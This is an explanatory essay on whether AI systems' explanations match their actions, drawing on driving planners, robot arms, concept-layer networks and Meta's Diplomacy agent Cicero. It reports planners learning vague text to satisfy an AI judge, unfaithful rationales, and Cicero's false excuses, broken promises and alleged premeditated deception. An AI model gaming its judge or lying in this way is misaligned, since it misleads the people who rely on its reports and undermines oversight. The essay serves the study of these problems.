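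In the table, the planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path changed appropriately without the text clearly identifying the hazard. Some of those changes may have happened by chance, because the models don't plan exactly the same path every time and the test had no repeat runs of the unaltered scenes for comparison. If the hazard did cause the changes, it influenced the path in a way that the text didn't describe, even after training designed to prevent this.

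### Writing for the judge

With any of these rewards, a model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of learning to report faithfully. If the judge penalizes contradictions between text and action, for example, the model can improve its score by describing its decisions more accurately or by making fewer definite statements.

The instructions for Gemini allow the second strategy. A justification passes the check against the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about movement, and it passes the check against the manoeuvre even if it is brief or imprecise. For example, "The car proceeds with care, given the conditions" would fit nearly any path. The format reward requires only that the fields aren't empty. The text scoring therefore doesn't favour a detailed reason over an uninformative one, whereas NVIDIA's rule gives no point for a trace without a recognisable manoeuvre.

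The worry is greater because Gemini wrote the traces the planner first learned from, labelled Pinocchio's training data, graded the results, created the hazards and judged the responses to them. If Gemini overrates a certain kind of sentence, Pinocchio has probably learned to do the same, and a planner that exploits this bias would score higher in the final test.

Foutter and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that they trained the critic on such varied mistakes because a badly calibrated critic can push the planner towards spurious consistency. They also cite evidence that, on most links, Gemini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They acknowledge that passing every check doesn't prove that a planner uses its text.

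The final scores are also more credible because Pinocchio, the critic, trained the planners but Gemini graded them, so a trick that works only on Pinocchio would not have raised those scores. The comparison with human graders is weaker support, because its 100 traces came from the data for training the critic, before any planner had been trained against it. People would also need to grade the trained planner's output, without knowing which planner wrote it. The researchers could also count how many justifications make a definite claim about speed or direction before and after training. If that number fell while consistency rose, vagueness would explain part of the gain.

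*Alpamayo-R1* uses a different defence, a training penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. NVIDIA added it to keep the model from over-fitting to noisy or biased rewards. The penalty limits how strange the text can become, but a small shift towards safer phrases would incur little of it. Foutter and colleagues set the same penalty to zero. NVIDIA also argues that large reasoning models judge driving explanations more reliably than they write them. Even if they do, judging whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

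### Choosing the movement that fits the plan

A robot can also enforce agreement while it works, without further training. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a method for robot arms that write a short plan before each stage of a task. The plan lists the steps, what the robot has done so far and what comes next, for example "pick up the soup". In the researchers' experience, the plan is usually right, and most failures happen because the arm does something else, such as picking up the cream cheese.

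SEAL works in three steps:

1. The robot's model generates ten possible series of movements for the current step.
2. A simulator plays each one out to predict the result.
3. GPT-4o receives the plan with images of the starting point and the result, and judges whether the result fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first series that passes.

Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. These are the success rates of the same model with and without SEAL, after training on their largest set of demonstrations:

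| Tasks | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

The gains are large and consistent, but they depend on at least one of the ten movements being good. SEAL didn't help with new combinations when the model had learned from the smallest set of demonstrations (16 per cent with SEAL and 18 without).

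SEAL also had an advantage that a real robot would lack, because it could try out candidates in exact copies of the simulated test world. When one passed, all the copies continued from its final state, so the robot in effect had up to ten attempts at each step and kept one that worked. In a real kitchen, it would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, and either could predict a firm grip on a cup that would actually slip.

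Checking ten candidates instead of one raised the average computing time per movement step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Each query to GPT-4o took much longer, 7 to 10 seconds, but the software runs the queries in the background and spreads that time over many steps. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially about whether the gripper was touching an object.

Wu and colleagues say that SEAL enforces faithfulness, meaning that the outcome matches the plan. This is closer to text-action consistency. Suppose a robot announces that it will take the blue cup, but the announcement has no effect on its arm, which reaches for one of five cups at random. The robot would take the announced cup 20 per cent of the time with a single attempt. If it simulated ten attempts, at least one would match 89 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge would select a match. The robot would then appear to act on its words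 nearly always, even though its network used them no more than before.

The robot as a whole depends on the text in this example, because GPT-4o reads it. If an engineer changed "blue" to "red", the robot would usually bring the red cup. SEAL can therefore make an announcement come true and make it a cause of what the robot does. But it doesn't show that the network chose its movements because of the plan, and it doesn't test the robot's stated reasons. If the robot had written "take the blue cup because the red one is dirty", GPT-4o would only have checked which cup the gripper held.

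Training against a judge can teach a model to make its text vaguer. SEAL avoids this problem because the plan is already fixed when selection begins and the model doesn't learn from the verdicts. If the plan is wrong, however, SEAL will help the robot carry it out.

### What NVIDIA claims for its latest model

NVIDIA released the weights of its largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 4 August 2026. Its model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists about 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million reasoning traces as training data. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds that the model went through reinforcement learning and can also output its intended manoeuvre as a label.

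NVIDIA promises "inspectable decisions" in its announcement. In a post for developers, it writes that the traces give insight into why the model made a decision and help determine whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or producing the action. These uses require faithful traces.

The post gives scores for many abilities, but none for whether the trace agrees with the path or whether the path depends on the trace. The average error of the best of six paths was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for the much smaller Alpamayo 1.5. The reasoning score, based on comparing traces with reference answers, was 0.433, up from 0.414. GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the same test, although NVIDIA lists no driving results for it. A model can evidently do well on this test by explaining what a driver should do, without deciding anything itself.

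The manoeuvre labels could help score agreement between text and action. NVIDIA suggests that an evaluator can check whether the path's shape fits the stated intention, but the published accuracy figures compare the labels with the correct answers, not with the model's own paths.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also write explanations for recorded drives, as training data for other models. By default, it receives the path the car took and explains it. If there is no recorded path, the developer can have the model predict one and then explain it. Such an explanation comes after the path, so it is different from the trace that the model writes before planning.

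The French trade magazine Techniques de l'Ingénieur writes that a car able to justify its manoeuvres could help settle legal disputes and ease the approval of self-driving cars, though it adds that the technology still has to prove itself in real vehicles. A court would need to know whether the car would have driven differently without the cause it named. Because the model's weights are public and it runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, independent researchers could start to test this by overwriting its traces, as Karnik and colleagues did with Alpamayo 1.5.

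## Building reports from the concepts the planner uses

Testers overwrite a driving model's trace because the planner might choose a path without using it. A designer can instead put the concepts that a report will mention into the calculation that chooses the path. The kitchen robot's program already works this way, because it must compare each cup's distance with 80 centimetres before it can pick one. A neural network has such a step only if someone builds it in.

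Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, built such a report in the form of a map. Their network estimates which areas around a self-driving car are occupied, and the planner uses these estimates directly as costs when it plans a path. Anyone who inspects the map therefore sees something the planner used. But the map doesn't explain the decision in words, so they still have to work out which part of it made the car brake.

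### A layer of named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, uses concepts that already have names, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a concept classifier into the middle of an existing planner. The earlier layers still process the scene. The classifier turns their output into concept values, and the last part of the planner has to use those values when it decides what the car should do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes that last part as a stage that scores possible paths. The order is:

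scene → internal features → concept values → scores for the paths → chosen path

The car shows the concept values on a dashboard as it drives. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls such explanations causally faithful because the final stage acts only on the concepts. If the concept values are that stage's only source of information about the scene, anything in the scene that affects the choice must do so through them. Tomov works for Motional and helped to develop CW-Net, but the argument depends on the design rather than on trust in the company.

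It doesn't follow that every concept with a high value is a reason for the choice. Suppose a much simpler planner has two options, stopping and driving on. Driving on always scores 1. The score for stopping is the sum of three concept values, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution to stopping | Choice if an engineer sets the value to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
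| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.70 | 2 | 1.40 | drive on |
| Close to cyclist | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | stop |
| At an intersection | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | stop |

Stopping scores 1.5, so the car stops. The stopped vehicle is the reason, because without it the score would fall to 0.1 and the car would drive on. The intersection has the highest value on the dashboard but adds nothing to the score. "I stopped because I'm at an intersection" would therefore be a rationalisation, even though the planner computed that concept and the final stage received it.

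A neural network doesn't usually combine its inputs in such a simple sum, so its concepts may have no fixed weights to look up. The engineer can still overwrite one concept's value, run the final stage again and see whether the chosen path changes. This is much easier than removing a vehicle from the camera images, and it needs no second drive. A report generator could run the same test after each decision and name only the concepts that changed the path when overwritten.

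### Training and its cost

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and these labels give its concept values their meaning. They also designed CW-Net to copy the driving decisions of the planner they had inserted it into, so the car drives as before.

Tomov reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1 per cent in a benchmark against leading driving algorithms. That is a small loss if it holds elsewhere. But an average can stay the same while individual decisions change, for example if the new planner brakes unnecessarily in one scene and avoids an unnecessary stop in another.

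CW-Net's explanations apply to the planner with the concept layer in it. If a company drove its cars with the original planner and ran CW-Net only to produce explanations, the concepts would describe a close imitation of the planner driving the cars. A decision tree fitted to a policy's choices has the same weakness.

### Three unexpected stops

The team tried CW-Net in a Motional test vehicle with a safety driver. Tomov writes that they used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so some of its behavior needed explaining. Three of the vehicle's stops work as small experiments because the concept values suggested a different explanation from the driver's natural one.

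In the first case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed the concept for a stopped vehicle, although there was no stopped vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone shows that the car would have stopped without it. This alone doesn't show that the stopped-vehicle concept was responsible, since something else at that spot could have raised the concept's value and separately caused the stop. The design makes this less likely because anything that influenced the planner had to pass through the concepts. Setting the stopped-vehicle value to zero and rerunning the final stage would have tested the concept's role directly.

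If the concept caused the decision to stop, the report "I stopped for a stopped vehicle" was faithful to that decision even though it was wrong about the road. Likewise, the kitchen robot's report that a cup was out of reach was faithful even though its camera had misjudged the distance.

The second stop happened near a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech press account, reports that the value for "close to another vehicle" was elevated. When the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on. This fits the concept explanation, but moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked vehicles instead of the car would have separated the two possible causes.

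In the third case, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped every time, and the driver assumed that it had taken the cyclist into account. But the planner's cyclist concept stayed nearly inactive. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car.

The accounts differ on what the car had detected. MIT AeroAstro writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle was detecting the cyclist properly. The Rundown's version reconciles the two accounts. It says the perception system had found the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to take in information about cyclists.

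No one could have inferred all this from the low value, which was also compatible with a planner that responded to the cyclist through some other concept, such as one for a nearby obstacle. But it gave the driver a reason for doubt, and Tomov says the driver became more cautious before the analysis showed that caution was warranted.

The case also shows that a concept report covers only the planner. CW-Net explains the planner's choices, but here the emergency system stopped the car, and a passenger who asks "Why did we stop?" needs to be told that. A language component that received only the planner's concepts and the fact that the car had stopped would have to explain the stop using those concepts, and would probably pick the wrong one. The decision record therefore needs to include which system controlled the car at that moment.

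### The participant studies

The researchers also tested whether the concepts helped people who weren't in the car. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. A second, on situational awareness, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed data from 99 people who had passed its attention checks.

MIT AeroAstro and The Rundown both report that the concepts helped people predict the vehicle's behaviour. MIT AeroAstro calls the improvement significant, but neither source gives its size. Centrum.cz adds that the concepts helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition. The expert group had only nine people, so a percentage based on it can be off by more than 30 points in either direction.

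Speed and steering make a fair comparison because they are real information about the car, but comparing against them doesn't show whether the concepts helped because they were faithful. To test that, the researchers could give a third group concept values from a different planner that drives similarly but for other reasons. If those values helped just as much, people would be benefiting from a readable description of the scene rather than from its faithfulness.

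The recordings for the larger study showed a vehicle driven by a person on public roads, so participants were not watching a car act on its planner's decisions. They also had no steering wheel or brake. The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes. It also cites the project's website, which describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A warning that takes several seconds to understand may be more useful to an engineer after the drive than to the driver.

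### Concept layers and probes

An engineer who doesn't want to alter a planner can read concepts from it with a probe. This is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a cyclist is near, from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. A probe can look exactly like a concept layer on a dashboard. The difference is in the wiring:

Concept layer: features → concepts → action

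Probe: features → action, and separately features → concepts

Suppose a learned policy replaces the kitchen robot's program, and a probe reads the colour of the chosen cup correctly from the network's internal state in 990 of 1,000 trials. The network clearly holds information about colour, but it may have picked this up while learning to tell cups from plates, and its choice may depend only on distance. If so, "I chose this cup because it is blue" would be a rationalisation, even though it rests on an accurate measurement of that internal state.

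Overwriting distinguishes a concept layer from a probe, just as it showed that the delivery robot's text and motor branches were separate. Overwriting a value in the concept layer can change the planner's choice, but changing the probe's output from "blue" to "red" changes only what the dashboard shows.

### Editing the activations of a VLA

VLAs usually have no concept layer, so to find out what one of them uses, an engineer has to change the activations themselves. One common method starts from examples. She runs the robot on many scenes in which it reaches for a red cup and many in which it reaches for a blue one, and records the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is a vector, *v*:

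*v* = average activation (red) − average activation (blue)

She then gives the robot a scene in which it would normally take the blue cup, and adds a multiple of *v* to the activation *h* at that layer while the network runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the edit. If the arm now goes to the red cup, the edit shows that the direction *v* can influence the choice, which a probe could not have shown.

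If the red cups in her examples were mostly on the left, *v* might represent "left" instead of "red", so she has to vary colour and position separately. A large edit can also disrupt the network enough to change what the arm does, regardless of what the added vector represents. To check for this, she can add a random vector of the same length. If that sends the arm to the red cup just as often, the result has nothing to do with colour.

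Adding *v* shows that the direction can change the choice, but not that the robot normally relies on it. For that she can remove it, by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*

If the robot now picks the wrong colour but still grips as well as before, it probably used this direction to select the cup. If nothing changes, the network may not use the direction, or it may also store the same information elsewhere.

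Another method starts from the activations rather than from a concept. The engineer trains a second network to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then looks at the scenes that activate each one. If a feature is active whenever the gripper is close to a cup, she might label it "about to grasp". That label is a hypothesis, because the feature might respond to anything large in the centre of the image. She would have to show the robot a close-up of a wall to find out.

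Even thorough tests of a feature don't show whether the robot's sentences report it faithfully. A VLA could select cups by a direction that clearly represents "red" and write "I took the nearest one". If editing the feature changes the movement but not the stated reason, the engineer has found a cause that the report leaves out.

### What a concept's name can hide

In a planner with a concept layer, the concept values affect the action, but their names may mislead. "Approaching stopped vehicle" became active on a road with no stopped vehicle. The activation means that the planner's internal features resembled those of training scenes with that label, but a driver would naturally take the display to mean that the car had detected a stopped vehicle. The Rundown notes that the published validation results include errors in concept classification, so a readable label doesn't establish what is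 on the road.

A concept that consistently has the wrong meaning is a bigger problem than an occasional false alarm. Suppose nearly all the training scenes labelled "close to cyclist" show a road with a painted cycle lane. The classifier may learn to detect the paint. The car then slows wherever there is a cycle lane and reports a cyclist as the reason. The concept's value did cause the car to slow, but its label is wrong. To detect this, a tester would have to show the planner a cyclist on a road without a cycle lane, and an empty cycle lane.

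Information can also leak through a concept's exact value. Suppose the original planner brakes earlier on wet roads, but the concept layer has no concept for wetness. Training rewards the new planner for copying the old one, so it could learn to give "approaching stopped vehicle" a value of 0.61 on dry roads and 0.64 on wet ones, and its final stage could learn to brake earlier when the value is above 0.63. The dashboard would show a little over 60 per cent both times. The report would name the stopped vehicle but not the wet road, even though the wet road made the car brake earlier.

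There is a lot of room for leakage. Three concepts allow only 8 combinations if each is either present or absent, but 101³, or 1,030,301, if each can take any whole percentage from 0 to 100. Leakage is also a reason to be cautious about a very small loss in driving performance. A short list of concepts leaves out much that matters on a road, so a planner that decides from them alone should arguably drive somewhat worse. If it doesn't, leakage is one possible explanation. Another is that the benchmark seldom requires anything the concepts leave out.

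Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before the final stage would block most of this hidden information, but it would also remove uncertainty the planner should be able to use, such as the difference between a 60 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of a stopped vehicle. A more specific check is to test whether a separate classifier can tell wet roads from dry ones using only the concept values, in scenes with the same concept labels. If it can, the engineer can swap the values between a wet scene and a dry one that are otherwise alike. If the braking point changes with the values, the final stage is using the hidden information.

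Adding a concept for wetness would help with this one case. A longer list of concepts leaves less information to leak, but it takes more labelling and gives the driver more to read. MIT AeroAstro mentions extending CW-Net to more concepts as future work.

### From concepts to sentences

CW-Net's dashboard shows concepts and their values, which leaves little room for invention. A passenger would probably prefer a sentence, but a language model that writes one can add information that wasn't in the concepts it received.

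Given the action "stop" and the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", the model might write, "I'm stopping because a van has broken down ahead." The planner has no concept for vans or breakdowns, so the model must have added both details, and the claim-by-claim check against a decision record would catch them. On the road with the traffic cone, even "there is a stopped vehicle ahead" would claim more than the planner could support. "I'm stopping because I think there's a stopped vehicle ahead" is more faithful, and a passenger who sees no vehicle could tell from it that the car has made a mistake.

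---

This note is for the editor and not for print. I left out S1, the preprint of the CW-Net paper. According to the researcher's note, requests for the Nature page were refused, including at other addresses, and using the preprint requires your confirmation, which I did not find. The section therefore relies on MIT, Motional and press accounts, and lacks the preprint's effect sizes, concept-accuracy figures and training details. I was not given a page for the 2026 study of VLA features, so that passage explains the method without reporting results.

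## Listeners' judgements and agents' messages in play

Listeners usually judge a robot's reports from the scene, the action and the wording. A passenger, for example, can check "I think there's a stopped vehicle ahead" against the road, but not against the planner's concept values. These judgements are good evidence of which reports people find convincing, but checking whether the reports match the decisions requires a log of both. The closest well-documented example comes from Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in a board game but has no body.

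### Rationales for a frog

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that explains moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must get past traffic and across floating logs. Sixty people played the game and explained each move aloud. The game paused after every move while software transcribed the explanation, which the player could correct. The researchers then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these moves to generate explanations like the players' from a game position and a move. An earlier version, described in *Rationalization* (2017), learned from artificial sentences modelled on the commentary of 12 players.

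Ehsan and colleagues call such a sentence a rationale, an explanation that justifies an action the way a person might. They write that a rationale need not reveal how the agent decided, and they accept this inaccuracy in return for speed and readability.

In the first study, 128 people watched five videos of single moves. Each video came with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and the human explanation that three researchers agreed was best. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 on whether it gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's rationales scored significantly higher than the random ones (coefficient 1.90) and lower than the best human ones.

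The moves in the videos came from human players, so the rationales had no agent's decision to match. The network's sentences were rated above a random sentence, which shows that they fitted the scene. The ratings also depended on which other explanations were on the screen. The best human explanations scored lower when shown beside sentences in the more detailed of the network's two styles, although their accuracy can't have changed.

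The two styles came from different inputs. One version of the network received only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, which is enough for a learning agent to play well. The first system used the same window, according to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), an overview of the project. The other version received the whole board and tended to write longer sentences about what might happen next.

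In a second study, 65 people compared the styles directly. The whole-board style gave more confidence to 48 of them, and the window style to 15. The results were similar when they imagined a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). If an agent chose its moves from the small window, a whole-board rationale could cite a log the agent had no information about. Listeners would probably still prefer it, because many valued signs of planning ahead. Some also judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reason themselves, which is close to a definition of plausibility.

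### Wrong explanations for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, varied whether a car's explanations were true. They made simulated driving videos in three versions, in which the car drove identically and only the explanation differed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also claimed that the car was merging right. Each of the 232 participants watched all three versions of nine scenes. These are the average results:

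| Judgement | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between versions was statistically significant. Participants' confidence in the car's driving was a further 0.45 points lower when the car claimed an action that would have caused an accident than when it claimed a harmless one. The effects may be smaller for a passenger who hears only one explanation, since the participants could compare three for the same scene.

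People lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it was arguably sensible. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misclassified the pedestrian, and it might make a worse mistake next time. If it did misclassify the pedestrian, the report is false but faithful, and the passenger is right to worry. If the planner registered a pedestrian and the language component wrote "cyclist", the passenger's worry about the driving is misplaced. The experiment can't separate these cases because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, with no decision record behind them.

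The study therefore measures how people react to explanations that contradict the scene. An explanation that fits the scene counts as accurate even if the reason it gives played no part in the decision. If a car reported "I stopped for a stopped vehicle" when no vehicle was there, a manufacturer that used ratings like these to choose between reports would have a reason to substitute "I stopped for the traffic cone". The change would make passengers more satisfied but remove the engineers' clue to the fault.

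People may also miss errors in explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to overlook them and believe the system. Kaufman's team chose to study driving partly because ordinary people can spot the errors. But passengers can't see the error if an explanation is wrong only about why the planner acted.

### A robot that thinks aloud

Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, studied a robot that talks to itself while it works with a person. Each of 27 volunteers used a tablet to set a virtual table with the robot, following rules of etiquette. The robot answered them in formal language and added "inner" sentences in a different voice and with different coloured lights. For instance, when a person asks it to put the knife on the wrong side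 of the plate, the robot asks aloud whether this is a test. If the person insists, it adds that it doesn't want to disappoint them, and moves the knife.

The sentence about disappointment came from a stored list, although it sounds like a reason. Each event on the tablet had a number, which the software used to look up a sentence. The researchers have a fuller architecture in which inner speech can trigger further reasoning and actions, but they simplified it so that every participant would hear the same sentences for the same events. They describe no component that assesses whether a person will be disappointed.

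The average trust score rose from 65.7 before the session to 68.9 afterwards. This rise is only just statistically significant, as its *t* value of 2.06 is about the threshold for 27 people. Ratings of how human the robot seemed rose more clearly, from 2.70 to 3.31 out of 5, while ratings of its safety did not change. The paper also marks a rise in likeability as significant, but the *t* value of 1.40 is too low.

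The pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting a control group, and they acknowledge that the increases might come just from spending time with a robot. If inner speech did cause the increases, scripted lines were enough to produce them, so higher trust would not be evidence that a robot's audible thoughts describe its decisions.

### Predicting the next action

Listeners rating explanations can't tell a faithful one from a rationalisation when both use the same words for the same action. The difference can appear only when the situation changes.

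This is why predicting behaviour is a better test than rating an explanation. For the kitchen robot, a listener might hear either "because you like blue" or "because the red one was out of reach", and then predict which cup it will bring next:

| Next situation | Prediction from "you like blue" | Prediction from "out of reach" | What the robot brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf unchanged | blue | blue | blue |
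| Cups swapped, so that blue is out of reach | blue | red | red |

A tester can't detect the false reason from the first row, so both explanations would get full marks in a test made up of ordinary situations. The tester has to choose situations in which the stated reason and the alternative reasons lead to different actions. The test also needs a group that hears no explanation, since people might predict correctly just from watching the robot.

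Participants made such predictions in the studies of decision-tree explanations and of the Concept-Wrapper Network, and the explanations helped in both. But good predictions are only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since an accurate description of a habit may be enough to produce them. A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions if it is too technical for listeners to use.

### How Cicero's plans reach its messages

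Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Their agreements aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people in 2022 and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. Cicero has separate components for planning and for writing messages, as many robots do. Its decisions are easy to compare with its messages, because an order such as "army to Belgium" is much more definite than a car's path.

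The planner predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's orders. It then gives the language model an intent, which specifies the message's content by listing Cicero's planned orders and the desired orders for the recipient, chosen from those the recipient might plausibly make. For example, if the intent has Cicero's unit moving into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model might write a message asking Italy for that support.

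The language model learned from messages between human players, which were not labelled with intents. The researchers couldn't use the orders each player later submitted as labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans. Instead, they trained another model on games in which players appeared to be truthful, and had it infer the orders that each message implied. In a small test, these labels matched the content of the messages 97 per cent of the time. The language model could therefore learn to express an intent accurately even from a message whose author had been lying.

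Experts then judged messages written for 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| What the language model received | Fits the plan | Fits the board |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76% | 62% |
| Conversation and board | 83% | 84% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 93% | 87% |

The middle row shows that messages can match the plan without depending on it. Without the plan, the model still wrote messages consistent with it in 105 of the 126 situations, presumably because many messages commit to nothing or suggest an obvious move. Adding the plan raised this to 117. One example gives better evidence that the words depend on the plan. The researchers kept the board the same and changed only the plan, and the messages changed to fit each new set of orders.

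Three main filters then remove bad messages. One group of classifiers looks for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a test. Another filter rejects a message if it makes the intended orders seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65 per cent of those that contradicted the intent and discarded 24 per cent of all messages. If those rates applied to the messages in the table, about 71 of every 1,000 would contradict the plan, and 25 of these would be among the 760 that passed, or about 3 per cent of them. This is only a rough estimate because the two tests used different messages.

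The last of the three filters estimates how the other players would respond to a message and rejects it if it would hurt Cicero's position. This filter can block an accurate message that reveals a coming attack. The remaining messages may all be true without warning the player who is about to lose a territory.

### Reasons that were not in the intent

An intent contains orders but no reasons, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions. The language model could still write explanations, and *AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), includes two examples.

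In one game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player later asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. People often give excuses like this, and its language model had learned from people. The answer was a rationalisation like the kitchen robot's, except that it was false.

In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first. The message alone doesn't show whether this explanation is faithful, but it might be, because the planner does predict the other players' moves. Someone with the planner's log could look up the probability the planner had assigned to a Russian attack, then change that prediction and see whether Cicero still attacked.

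### Counting broken commitments

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. They trained software to extract the promised moves from each message and compare them with the sender's final orders. If a player wrote that a fleet would go to Sweden but ordered it to Norway, the software counted this as a broken commitment. The players also marked each message they received as true or a lie.

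| Messages to human players | Number | Recipient marked as a lie | Software found a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Cicero | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| From people | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected one another, yet the software found about half as many broken commitments in Cicero's messages as in theirs. They also judged one another's messages poorly, identifying five of the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. Knowing that a program was taking part may have made the players more suspicious of messages that seemed artificial.

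The counts are uncertain. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they agreed with 20 of the software's 39 findings and found 8 cases that it had missed. If it was equally accurate on Cicero's messages to people, its 53 findings would correspond to about 38 real cases. The software also can't detect a false promise of friendship that mentions no move. The percentages are shares of all messages, including greetings and questions, so the share of promises that Cicero broke must be higher.

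Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. Some copies could exchange normal messages, some only messages about moves, and some only random messages from old games. The type of message made no significant difference to how well the copies did, so Cicero's success is no evidence that its messages were accurate. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, goes further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling Cicero's talk "not reflective of what it's actually doing". His team's figures don't support a claim that broad, at least for messages that name a move.

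### Misstated plans and changed plans

A broken commitment can arise in two ways, because Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. To tell them apart, a tester needs the plan at the time of the message as well as the final order. Suppose Cicero writes, "I'm moving to Belgium":

| Plan when it wrote the message | Final order | What happened |
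|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Belgium | Accurate message, plan kept |
| Belgium | Holland | Accurate message, plan changed later |
| Holland | Holland | Message misstated the plan |
| Holland | Belgium | Message misstated the plan, which then changed to match |

Comparing messages with final orders counts both the second and third rows as broken commitments. It does not flag the fourth, although that message was unfaithful when Cicero sent it. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents and used them to measure persuasion, but Cicero sent 20,270 messages, so there are too few logged intents to give a separate plan for each message.

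Both faults do occur. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, without giving a number for the 40 games. Changes of plan follow from the design, because a promise has little hold on the planner. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected value of the action, *τ*(*a*) is how likely a person would be to take it after the same conversation, and *λ* is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised to move to Belgium, which makes that move 50 per cent likely for a person, while a move to Holland is 5 per cent likely. This difference gives Belgium an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.50/0.05), or about 0.007, so Cicero will break its promise if Holland's expected value is higher by more than that.

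A message that was accurate when Cicero sent it can still mislead someone who acts on it after the plan has changed. The same would apply to a delivery robot that announces a route and then takes another. The robot could avoid this by sending a correction when its plan changes. If it sent none and then changed its plan back, a later comparison of the announcement with the robot's final action would not reveal that a correction was missing.

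### The dispute over deception

In an online question-and-answer session, Cicero's developers, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Park and colleagues reject this account, citing a transcript from one of Meta's games. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero reported back to Germany. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the promise to England, because the agreement with Germany came first, and they call this premeditated deception.

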